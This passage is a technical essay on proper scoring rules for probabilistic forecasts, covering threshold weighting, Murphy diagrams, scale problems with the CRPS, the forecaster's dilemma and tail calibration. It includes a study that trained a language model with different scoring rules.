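The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. If the event does not happen, a forecast of p leads to unnecessary protection at every threshold below p, and integrating 2θ from 0 to p gives p², the Brier penalty. The logarithmic score's weight is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is about 25 times as large at a threshold of 1% as at 50%. The weight w(θ) also measures how sharply the entropy arch bends at θ. The arch for counting correct calls is a tent that bends only at its peak, so all of the weight is at 50%.

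Forecasts of 1% and 10% lead to different decisions only at thresholds between those two numbers. If the true probability is 5%, protection is worth buying only at thresholds below 5%. The forecast of 1% therefore leads to the wrong decision at thresholds from 1% to 5%, and the forecast of 10% does so from 5% to 10%. The average cost of a wrong decision is the distance between the threshold θ and 5%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it ranks the forecast of 10% second because that forecast is wrong over the wider range. The logarithmic score gives more weight to the lower range, which reverses the order.

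The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every value of a quantity, so it is also a mixture of decisions. Ehm and colleagues note that a similar representation does not seem feasible for all proper rules when there are three or more possible outcomes.

### Ten forecasters and three winners

Researchers long believed that the choice of proper rule made little practical difference. Staël von Holstein wrote in 1970 that different rules lead to "essentially the same rankings". Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, suspected that this conclusion depended on comparing only a few popular rules. They used a family of rules with the weights

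w(θ) = θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score. If α is larger than β, high thresholds get more weight.

Their data came from a website where more than 1,000 members of the public forecast over 200 world events. People chose their own questions, so it was hard to find forecasters with questions in common. Merkle and Steyvers found ten who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions. They ranked these ten under the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a rule with α = 9 and β = 3, whose weight peaks at a threshold of 80%. The table gives the ranks of four of the ten.

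| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score | α = 9, β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No. 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No. 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| No. 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No. 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Each rule ranked a different forecaster first. The correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rankings of all ten forecasters was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Forecaster 1 often gave extreme probabilities, and the logarithmic score penalized the wrong ones heavily. The Brier ranking was much closer to the ranking under the third rule, with a correlation of 0.81. With 21 questions, one or two confident mistakes can move a forecaster many places, so these correlations could be quite different over a longer track record.

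In a second comparison, Merkle and Steyvers took 624 forecasters who had each answered at least eight questions and compared each person with the average forecast on the questions that person had chosen. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%, a typical "wisdom of crowds" result. Under a score with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which puts most of the weight on low thresholds, the average beat only 333, or 53%. On this website, "yes" usually meant a change from the status quo, such as a new leader or a new conflict. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it was more likely than individuals to give a low probability to a change that happened.

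The second rule is an unusual choice, and it barely distinguishes between forecasts above 70%. Whenever α and β were equal, as they are in the Brier and logarithmic scores, the average beat just over 80% of individuals. The result depended mainly on how much weight the rule gave to low thresholds relative to high ones.

### Comparing forecasters at every threshold

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by plotting each forecaster's average loss L_θ against the threshold θ. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, after similar plots that the meteorologist Allan Murphy described in 1977. The area under each curve is half the forecaster's Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster dominates the second and has at least as good a mean score under every proper rule, because no proper rule gives any threshold a negative weight.

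For the three rain forecasters from the first section, the total losses over five days are:

| Threshold | Anna | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 15% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 35% | 0 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Checking the remaining thresholds confirms that Anna dominates Carla, but Anna does not dominate Ben. On day 1 she gave rain an 80% chance and he gave it 100%, so someone who acts only on forecasts above 90% would have been better off with Ben. Ben's and Carla's curves also cross, so Ben can rank above Carla on the Brier score and below her on the logarithmic score.

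With real track records, it is enough to check the thresholds at and just below each probability that the forecasters stated, because the difference between two curves is a straight line from one stated probability to the next.

Ehm and colleagues applied this test to an artificial version of the ten-forecaster data, which Merkle and Steyvers had published. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs: forecaster 3 dominated forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominated forecaster 10. Agreement among a few popular rules is weaker evidence than dominance. Forecaster 3 ranked above forecaster 9 under all three of Merkle and Steyvers's rules, but forecaster 9 had the lowest loss at thresholds between 2% and 4%. A proper rule that put most of its weight on those thresholds would rank forecaster 9 above forecaster 3.

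Dominance does occur in practice. Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. One came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' forecasts, and the other from a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the economists had the lower loss at every threshold, though the difference was statistically clear only at low ones. The economists probably did better partly because they had seen data published during the quarter, which the model didn't use.

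### When all proper rules must agree

An ideal forecaster gives the correct probability given everything they know. Suppose one ideal forecaster knows only that it rains on 30% of days. Another also sees a weather map, and so knows that the chance of rain is 10% on half of the days and 50% on the other half. The second forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, and the better expected logarithmic score, 0.51 against 0.61.

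The same order holds under every proper rule. An ideal forecaster's expected score is the height of the entropy arch at the stated probability. The arch is concave, so its average height at 10% and 50% cannot exceed its height at 30%. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves a general result for outcomes of any kind. If one ideal forecaster knows everything another ideal forecaster knows and more, the better-informed one has the better expected score under every strictly proper rule, unless the extra information never changes the forecast.

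*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* compares five simulated forecasters. Lucy, Muli and Hannah are ideal forecasters, with Muli knowing more than Lucy and Hannah more than Muli. Penny, a pessimist, and Omar, an optimist, have the same information as Hannah but use it badly. The CRPS and the logarithmic score both ranked Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy, while an improper rule ranked Penny first.

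All proper scores can agree on which forecaster is better even when neither has all of the other's information. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) derives conditions for one forecast of an average to dominate another, including when each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. For calibrated forecasts of yes/no events, a simple version follows from the arch. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and 80% equally often, another says 40% and 60% equally often, and both are calibrated. The first has the better expected score under every strictly proper rule, whatever information each used.

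*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) shows that all proper scoring rules rank forecasters the same way if the forecasters have nested information, correct models and no error in estimating their models' parameters. If any of these conditions fails, as is usual in real competitions, the ranking can depend on the rule.

One of Patton's simulations imitates daily stock returns, which have a longer tail for losses than for gains. The first forecast is a normal distribution with its variance estimated from the last 100 days. It has the wrong shape, but it requires only one estimate. The second forecast gives each of the last 100 returns a probability of 1%, which can capture the long tail but is noisier. Over 10,000 simulated days, the normal forecast had the better CRPS. When Patton weighted the CRPS towards large losses, the second forecast scored better, even though both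 versions of the CRPS are strictly proper.

Patton also compared real forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. These were single numbers, so he used the counterpart of proper rules for forecasts of an average. Such scores, which include squared error, have their lowest expected value when the forecaster reports their true average. On squared error, the Federal Reserve staff came first, followed by the professional forecasters and then a survey of consumers. The order changed under other scores in the same family, which penalize errors in one direction more than the other. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the data show that rankings can change but not which forecasts were better.

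The conditions don't matter in some special cases. For forecasts of proportions that add up to one, *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) identifies a kind of average for which every suitable score gives the same ranking. The evaluator still has to decide whether forecasters should predict that average, and choosing a different target can change the ranking.

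### Should a correct classification always score better?

With three or more classes, a proper score can rank a forecast that favours the wrong class above one that favours the correct class. Suppose class 1 is the true one, and lower scores are better. A forecast of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) favours the correct class and has a Brier score, summed over the classes, of 0.653. A forecast of (0.49, 0.51, 0) favours the wrong class but scores 0.520. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking, with 1.08 for the first forecast and 0.71 for the second.

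Ahmadian and colleagues objected to this in 2025. They called a rule "superior" if every forecast that favours the correct class scores better than every forecast that doesn't, and proposed adding a fixed penalty whenever the favourite is wrong. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, works out how large the penalty has to be. With c classes, a forecast that favours the correct class can have a Brier score as bad as (c − 1)/c, when it is almost evenly spread. A forecast that favours the wrong class can score as well as ½, when it is almost evenly split between the true class and one other. The penalty must be larger than the overlap:

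(c − 1)/c − ½ = (c − 2)/(2c)

Under the Brier score, summed over c classes, a forecast that gives the highest probability to the wrong class can beat one that gives it to the right class by any margin below 1/2 − 1/c. For three classes this limit is 1/6, a quarter of the misclassification penalty proposed in 2025. For two classes it is zero, so the problem doesn't arise with yes/no events. For the logarithmic score, the limit is ln(c/2).

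The penalized score is still strictly proper if it adds a proper count of wrong calls to a strictly proper score. The count is not proper if every tied class counts as correct, because a forecaster who gives all classes equal probability is then never penalized. Suppose the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. With any penalty above about 0.093, the forecaster gets a better expected score by reporting three equal probabilities than by reporting the true ones. A fixed rule for choosing one class from each tie prevents this.

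The demand itself is harder to defend. In the example, the forecast with the better score gave the true class a 49% chance, compared with 34% in the other forecast, and correctly ruled out class 3. It was worse only for someone who has to pick the most likely class and has no use for the other probabilities. For that person, accuracy already measures what matters. A penalty also makes the score jump, because moving a tiny amount of probability from one class to another can change the most likely class and trigger the full penalty.

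Ahmadian points out that the guarantee covers single forecasts, not averages, so it does not ensure that the forecaster with more correct favourites has the better mean score. Ahmadian also notes that larger penalties make the score little more than a count of errors. The software released with the 2025 paper combined the penalty with a Brier score averaged over the classes instead of summed. With 13 classes, this is equivalent to adding a penalty of 12 to the summed score, which is at most 2 before the penalty.

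An experiment with image classifiers did not settle whether the penalty is useful. It used the penalized scores to choose which version of a model to keep during training. With ten classes, larger penalties were associated with slightly better classification, but the pattern could not be distinguished from noise, and it did not appear with 47 classes. The comparison meant to isolate the effect of superiority also failed, because the supposedly non-superior scores were rescaled versions of the penalized ones.

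### Training forecasters on different rules

The scoring rule used to train a model helps determine which forecasts it learns, because real models can't learn the true probabilities. A model that could would learn the same forecasts under any strictly proper rule. In *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, Hu and Kash (2025) study the same problem in statistical models too simple to match the truth. They find that changing the weights in a score changes which version of the model fits best.

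Turtel and colleagues compared five rules by training one version of the language model GPT-OSS-120B with each, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events. The rules were the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores and two from Merkle and Steyvers's family, one with more weight on low thresholds (α = 2, β = 8) and one with its weight around 50% (α = 8, β = 8). The model produced eight answers to each question, and training raised the probability of answers that scored better than the group's average. They then tested the versions on 965 new questions.

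| Training rule | Mean logarithmic score | Mean Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| α = 2, β = 8 | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| α = 8, β = 8 | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores give the same ranking here, except that the top two change places, and their Brier scores differ by 0.0005. Every trained version had a significantly better Brier score than the original model. The version trained with the rule that puts its weight around 50% did worst of the five, perhaps because that rule barely distinguishes between low probabilities and only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes".

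According to a statistical model of the versions' errors, training on the Brier score added the most useful information to the forecasts, while training on the logarithmic score reduced random variation the most. This matters in practice because averaging several forecasts removes much of the random variation but cannot add missing information.

The main comparison used one base model and one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic training with three random seeds. The difference in error types remained, but small differences in overall score depended on the seed. Some versions also wrote up to seven times as much text as others, so they did not receive equal amounts of computation. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the training rule shapes a model's errors, but it can't show which rule is best.

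### Choosing a rule before seeing the results

One way to choose the weights in the threshold mixture is to start from the decisions that people will make. Suppose a city can salt its roads for $10,000 and prevent $100,000 of damage if they freeze. It should salt when the chance of ice is above 10%, so errors around 10% matter most. A rule with all its weight at 10% would match this decision exactly, but it would give forecasters no reason to distinguish 11% from 90%. Spreading the weight over all thresholds, with most of it near 10%, makes the rule strictly proper and allows for uncertainty about the costs.

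Merkle and Steyvers give a procedure for choosing a rule from their family. The evaluator first sets c = α/(α + β) to reflect the relative cost of false alarms, which would be 10% for the city, and then chooses the sum α + β, which controls how tightly the weight gathers around c. If the sum is too large, very different forecasts can get nearly equal scores. With α = 30 and β = 90, for example, someone who always says 50% scores almost the same as someone who always says 85%. In their data, the sum had little effect on rankings when c was between 20% and 80%, but more when c was extreme. For a threshold of 10%, an evaluator should therefore try several sums on simulated forecasts first.

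When forecasts are of quantities, an evaluator can weight the CRPS towards the values that affect decisions, as Patton did with stock losses. A hospital with 100 to 150 beds available could give more weight to thresholds in that range. The evaluator must fix the weights in advance and apply them to each threshold whatever the outcome.

Patton argues that organisers should announce one specific rule, because forecasters can then adjust their imperfect models to it. He also warns that averaging several measures can hide a forecaster's advantage on the one that matters. Ehm and colleagues agree that organisers who pay forecasters should disclose the rule, but they recommend Murphy diagrams for cases like a national weather service, whose many users have different and often unknown costs. If the service needs a single ranking, it can use the Brier score, because that score weights all thresholds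 equally. It can also publish the diagram so that users can check the thresholds they care about.

Propriety limits what forecasters can gain by misreporting, but it constrains whoever chooses the rule much less. An evaluator who had seen Merkle and Steyvers's results could have made forecaster 3, 5 or 7 the winner and defended the chosen rule as strictly proper. Publishing the rule and its weights before the first outcome is known prevents this.

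## Units, rare events and tails

Even when the scoring rule is announced in advance, some questions can count more than others. A mean CRPS formally weights every question equally, but CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, so the quantities that vary most contribute most of the total.

Suppose two forecasters predict a river's level, which has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and its flow, which has a standard deviation of 100 cubic metres per second. Both quantities follow normal distributions, and both forecasters get the means right. Forecaster A gives the level twice its true standard deviation and gets the flow exactly right. Forecaster B gets the level exactly right and makes the flow forecast 10% too wide. If the true standard deviation is σ and the forecast one is s, the extra expected penalties are

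CRPS: (√(2(σ² + s²)) − s − σ) / √π

Logarithmic score: ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − ½

| Forecaster | Mistake | Extra CRPS | Extra logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | level forecast 100% too wide | 0.092 | 0.318 |
| B | flow forecast 10% too wide | 0.134 | 0.009 |

A ranks first on the CRPS, even though A's mistake is much larger relative to the quantity being forecast. The logarithmic penalty depends only on the ratio of s to σ, so B ranks first on it by a wide margin. The CRPS ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Reporting the level in centimetres raises A's extra CRPS to 9.2 and moves B into first place.

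In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) call a rule locally scale invariant if a small error, proportional to the true spread, receives the same penalty whatever that spread is. The logarithmic score has this property. With the CRPS, the penalty grows in proportion to the spread, and with squared error it grows with the square of the spread.

The problem also arises when every outcome has the same unit. Bolin and Wallin fitted a model to daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, and found that leaving out the 20 or so busiest segments halved the mean CRPS. They also simulated 500 series of 600 values, with volatility that rose and fell, and compared the true model with versions that were too wide or too narrow. The true model had the best mean CRPS considerably less often than it had the best mean logarithmic score. With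 enough data it would always have the best mean CRPS, but in smaller samples the most volatile stretches add a lot of noise to the mean.

Larger quantities should sometimes count for more. Bolin and Wallin point out that if the outcomes are cases of a disease in different counties, a scale-invariant score gives a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one.

### The scaled CRPS

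Bolin and Wallin's remedy is the scaled CRPS. With lower scores better, and X and X′ again two independent draws from the forecast, it is

scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

The first term divides the forecast's average distance from the outcome by the forecaster's stated spread. On its own, this would reward forecasters for overstating the spread, so the second term penalizes larger stated spreads.

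The same construction makes a new proper score from any proper score S that is always positive. Divide S(P, y) by the forecast's own entropy H(P), and add ln H(P). If the truth is Q, the expected result is at least

H(Q)/H(P) + ln H(P)

because no report has an expected score below H(Q). The function c/x + ln x is lowest at x = c, so this can't be less than 1 + ln H(Q), which is exactly what an honest forecaster expects. Applied to the CRPS, the construction gives the scaled CRPS, apart from constants.

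In the river example, the extra scaled CRPS is 0.137 for A and 0.003 for B, so B ranks first, as it does under the logarithmic score. Unlike the logarithmic score, the scaled CRPS can be computed without a density, so it works for ensembles.

The scaled CRPS cannot compare a single-valued forecast with a probabilistic one, because a single-valued forecast has no spread (E|X − X′| = 0). An ensemble whose members all predict a dry day has the same problem. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm, and adjusting the first term to match, keeps the score finite and proper, but Bolin and Wallin leave open how to choose the constant.

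Scale invariance does not protect a ranking from outliers either. Bolin and Wallin also propose a robust CRPS, which counts any distance above a limit c as c. It stays proper because the limit applies to both distances in the formula, unlike the FluSight challenge's cap, which applies to the final score. But because c is fixed, the robust CRPS only guards against errors that are large in absolute terms. They knew of no proper rule that guards against outcomes that are extreme relative to their own spread.

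Another way to remove the units is to replace each outcome by its probability integral transform, V = F(y), and compute the CRPS of a uniform forecast for V. Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, show that the result is ⅓ − V + V². They use it to test experts' calibration. It would be a poor score for ranking, because it is lowest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median. A forecaster could get close to the best score every time by issuing a very wide distribution centred in roughly the right place. Nane and Cooke note that the score also does not penalize location bias. Outcomes that always land at the forecast's 90% quantile score the same as outcomes that alternate between the 10% and 90% quantiles.

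### Scoring on a log scale

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS or the weighted interval score. The score stays proper because this is the same as scoring a forecast of ln y. For a single-valued forecast ŷ, the penalty becomes |ln ŷ − ln y|, which is 0.69 for predicting 200 cases when there are 100, and also for predicting 20,000 when there are 10,000.

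The log scale suits quantities that grow exponentially. Suppose weekly cases double from 1,000 to 2,000. One forecaster expected no growth and predicted 1,000, while another expected twice the actual growth rate and predicted 4,000. Their errors in the growth rate are the same size, so the log scale penalizes them equally. The natural scale penalizes the first forecaster half as much as the second, because their predictions were off by 1,000 and 2,000 cases.

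Bosse and colleagues tested this on seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and December 2022. For the Hub's ensemble forecast of cases two weeks ahead, the weighted interval score grew roughly as the 0.88th power of the predicted median. The typical penalty for a forecast of 100,000 cases was therefore about 3,200 times that for a forecast of 10. On the log scale, the two penalties differed by a factor of about 2.

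For any one outcome, the models mostly kept their order when the scale changed. But their relative average scores changed considerably, because different weeks and places dominated the average. On the natural scale, models were penalized most for predicting further growth after a peak had passed. The log scale penalized them more for missing the start of a wave while numbers were still low. The ILM-EKF model, which tended to overshoot, did better on the log scale. The Hub's ensemble ranked first on both.

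The main practical difficulty is that zero has no logarithm. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count before taking logs, but the size of this offset affects the ranking. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest locations had the most weight, and with a very large offset, the weights were nearly the same as on the natural scale. Forecasts whose intervals include zero can also look extremely wide on the log scale.

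Taking logarithms of the scores instead of the data makes the scores improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models scored best after this transformation. The cause is the same as with the square root in the Brier Index.

Taking logarithms removes differences in scale only if the spread is roughly proportional to the level. If two quantities both average 1,000 but have standard deviations of 1 and 100, their standard deviations on the log scale still differ by a factor of about 100.

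### Dividing by a baseline's score

Another remedy is to divide each forecaster's mean score for each quantity by a baseline's mean score for that quantity, then average the ratios. Suppose a baseline in the river example has a mean CRPS of 0.6 for the level and 60 for the flow. A's extra penalty becomes 0.15 and B's 0.002, so B ranks first. Dividing only the overall means would not change the ranking, because every forecaster's mean would have the same divisor. Bracher and colleagues note that two large forecasting competitions, M4 and M5, used scaled versions of the interval score and the quantile loss.

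Dividing by the baseline's score makes the ratio improper, because that score depends on the outcomes. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this but call the practice established and largely unproblematic. That seems right for long series, where any one outcome barely moves the baseline's mean score and so hardly affects the forecaster's incentive. Dividing question by question is much riskier, because a baseline that happens to be almost exactly right produces a tiny divisor and an enormous ratio. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using a divisor fixed in advance, such as the baseline's mean score in earlier years.

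### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasters after disasters, but if only the extreme outcomes count, always predicting extremes becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this statistical problem with two cases. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. The scientists were later acquitted. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it.

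If an evaluator scores forecasters only on days when it rained, their best report is a 100% chance of rain every day. This scoring method has the same flaw as the doubled Brier penalty in an earlier section, because it multiplies each score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. If a forecaster's belief is the density g, the best report is the density proportional to w(y)g(y). When the weight is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, that report gives no probability to values below the threshold.

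Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to show how badly this can distort a ranking. Each outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ varies so that the outcomes overall follow N(0, 1). The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution. The unconditional forecaster issues N(0, 1) every time. The extremist also knows μ, but shifts the true distribution up by 2.5 in every forecast.

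| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% | Logarithmic score, all outcomes | Logarithmic score, highest 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes but the best on the highest 5%, because extreme outcomes are usually partly due to chance. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on average at 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, and the extremist's at 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. If the outcomes were much more predictable, the perfect forecaster would also score best on the extreme ones. The dilemma is therefore worst in fields such as seismology and macroeconomics, where even the best forecasts leave a lot of uncertainty.

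There is some evidence of this in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues cite a study by Denrell and Fang, which found that economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight inside the integral:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

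At each threshold x, the weighted score is still the Brier score for the event "at most x", multiplied by a weight that does not depend on the outcome, so it is proper. It includes every day, even ordinary ones, and therefore penalizes false alarms.

Suppose the weight is 1 above 30°C and 0 below. An alarmist always forecasts a high between 30°C and 40°C, with every value equally likely. A complacent forecaster always gives zero probability to highs above 30°C. On a day that reaches 35°C, the alarmist's penalty is 0.8°C and the complacent forecaster's is 5°C. On a day that stays below 30°C, the alarmist's penalty is 3.3°C and the complacent forecaster's is zero. If the hot days all reach 35°C, the alarmist has the lower average penalty only if hot days make up more than 44% of all days. An evaluator who looked only at the hot days would prefer the alarmist however rare those days were.

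In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only thresholds above 1.64, the level that 5% of outcomes exceed, gives 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The censored likelihood score is a similar variant of the logarithmic score. It uses the forecast density if the outcome is above the threshold, and otherwise uses only the forecast probability of an outcome below the threshold. It ranks the three forecasters in the same order, with scores of 0.164, 0.204 and 2.205.

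Evaluators can also select cases without harm if they use only information that was available when the forecasts were made. For example, honest reporting is still optimal when evaluators score only the days with an official storm warning, as long as the forecasters can't influence the warnings.

Lerch and colleagues then compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Two used only past inflation, and the other two also used economic growth, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. One model of each pair had fixed coefficients and volatility, and the other let them drift over time. The table gives scores for forecasts of inflation in the current quarter. Inflation counts as high when it is above 0.98%, as it was in about a tenth of the quarters.

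| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, high-inflation quarters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation only, fixed | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Inflation only, drifting | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Four variables, fixed | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| Four variables, drifting | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The fixed model with four variables ranks last over all quarters but first on the high-inflation quarters alone. It ranks last again under the threshold-weighted CRPS. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models also seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is absurd.

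For economic growth, the drifting model that used only past growth had a CRPS of 0.292 over all quarters, against 0.330 for its fixed counterpart. On the quarters with growth below 0.1%, the fixed model did slightly better, scoring 0.654 against 0.659, and its lead was larger for forecasts a year ahead, at 0.870 against 0.970. Each variable had only about ten selected quarters, so luck probably contributed to these reversals too.

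If the threshold weight is zero below the threshold, the weighted score is proper but not strictly proper. A weight that rises smoothly and never reaches zero avoids this problem. The weighted score also depends on scale, as the CRPS does, which matters for extreme rainfall in places with very different climates. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that accuracy is equally important in all these places, because each has built its infrastructure for its own climate. They therefore divide the weighted score by its expected value and add a logarithm, as in the scaled CRPS.

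The problem is more serious if no outcome exceeds the threshold. The penalty then depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, and the one who put least there gets the best score. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance every year. In 82% of 20-year records there is no flood, and a forecaster who always said 0% ranks above one who correctly said 1%. Scoring only the disasters has the opposite effect and favours forecasters who overstate the risk. In one of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, with 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, weighted scores increasingly favoured the incorrect forecast, which had a thinner tail, as the threshold rose.

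Even in simulations designed to suit them, the weighted scores did not consistently detect the better forecast more often than unweighted ones. Theory explains this when one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, because the most powerful test between them uses the ratio of their likelihoods, which the unweighted logarithmic score measures. Weighting seems most useful for matching the score to a user's decisions, but it does little to make up for a shortage of extreme outcomes.

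### How wrong a tail can be

Suppose outcomes follow the standard normal distribution. A forecaster reports a mixture that puts 99.9% of the weight on the true distribution and 0.1% on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The true chance of an outcome above 6 is about 1 in a billion, but the forecaster puts it at about 1 in 3,600. This mistake adds 0.0000018 to an expected CRPS of 0.56.

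Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that every proper rule has this weakness if its expected scores are finite. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. The forecaster reports the mixture M = λF + (1 − λ)G. Far enough out, the tail of M is practically just F's tail multiplied by λ, however small λ is. But the extra expected penalty satisfies

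d(M, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × d(G, F)

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero with λ.

The proof uses propriety twice. If outcomes followed M, reporting M would be at least as good as reporting G:

λS(M, F) + (1 − λ)S(M, G) ≤ λS(G, F) + (1 − λ)S(G, G)

Because the score is proper, reporting M cannot have a better expected score than reporting F when outcomes follow F, so S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Replacing S(M, F) with S(F, F) and rearranging gives the bound. The bound also applies to threshold-weighted scores, because they are proper too.

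The true distribution still has the best expected score under a strictly proper rule, but a forecast with a different tail can come arbitrarily close to that score, so even a tiny difference in scores does not guarantee that two forecasts have similar tails. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no score can directly elicit the extreme value index, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is, the way squared error elicits the mean.

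In practice, leaving out a real heavy tail is the more dangerous mistake. If outcomes follow the mixture in the example and the forecaster reports the standard normal distribution, the extra expected CRPS is again 0.0000018, because the CRPS divergence is symmetric. The extra expected logarithmic score is about 0.04, which is large enough to matter. But nearly all of it comes from the one outcome in a thousand drawn from the wide distribution, and a record of 1,000 outcomes has a 37% chance of containing none.

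Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the argument is too broad, since it applies equally to ordinary features such as the variance. If the rare component in the example had a standard deviation of 1,000, the forecast's variance would be about 1,000 instead of 1, yet its expected CRPS would rise by only about 0.0002. They think the underlying limit is the amount of data. If n outcomes are available and nλ is small, no method can tell M from G without further assumptions about how the tail relates to the rest of the distribution. They still consider mean scores useful for forecasts of, say, the year's heaviest rainfall, which an evaluator can compare with past yearly maxima.

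Both sides seem to be right. A ranking by mean score is evidence of how well forecasters perform over the range of values that outcomes have reached, but a claim about a once-in-a-thousand-years flood has to rest mostly on theory. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses proper scores to evaluate general-purpose machine-learning models for tables of data, lists among its limitations that forecasts with similar scores can have different tails.

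### Checking calibration in the tail

An evaluator can also check extreme forecasts directly. A forecaster can have a flat PIT histogram and still be unreliable about extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, call forecasts tail calibrated at a threshold t if they meet two conditions:

- Outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts said they would on average.
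- Among the outcomes that do exceed t, the values of (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The formula in the second condition is the PIT for the part of the forecast above t. The two conditions separate how often extremes happen from how severe they are, whereas a single score combines frequency and severity.

The second condition selects cases by their outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma, but the first counts every case and so detects exaggeration. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the extremist assigns an average probability of 81% to outcomes above 1.64, but only 5% of outcomes are that high. Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration can't rank forecasters by itself, because the unconditional forecaster in the same simulation satisfies both conditions without using any information about μ.

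Wessel and colleagues tested three types of model for correcting forecasts of UK wind speeds: simple formulas, neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution, and generative models that produce simulated values. None of them, even the more flexible ones, was tail calibrated for extreme winds. Training on a proper score does not guarantee tail calibration, because sharper forecasts can offset poor calibration in an imperfect model's mean score.

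They then trained the models to minimise the mean score plus either a weighted score or a penalty for tail miscalibration. The penalty made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but worsened overall calibration and performance. A wind-farm operator who mainly needs to know when to shut down turbines might accept that, even though the penalised model would rank lower on the mean CRPS.

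## Telling skill from luck

Even when the scoring rule and the weights suit the purpose, the forecaster with the lowest mean score may have been lucky. A mean score estimates what a forecaster would score over unlimited questions of the same kind, so the ranking based on it is also an estimate. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2021) warns that the uncertainty is usually large when there are few forecasts.

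### How many questions it takes

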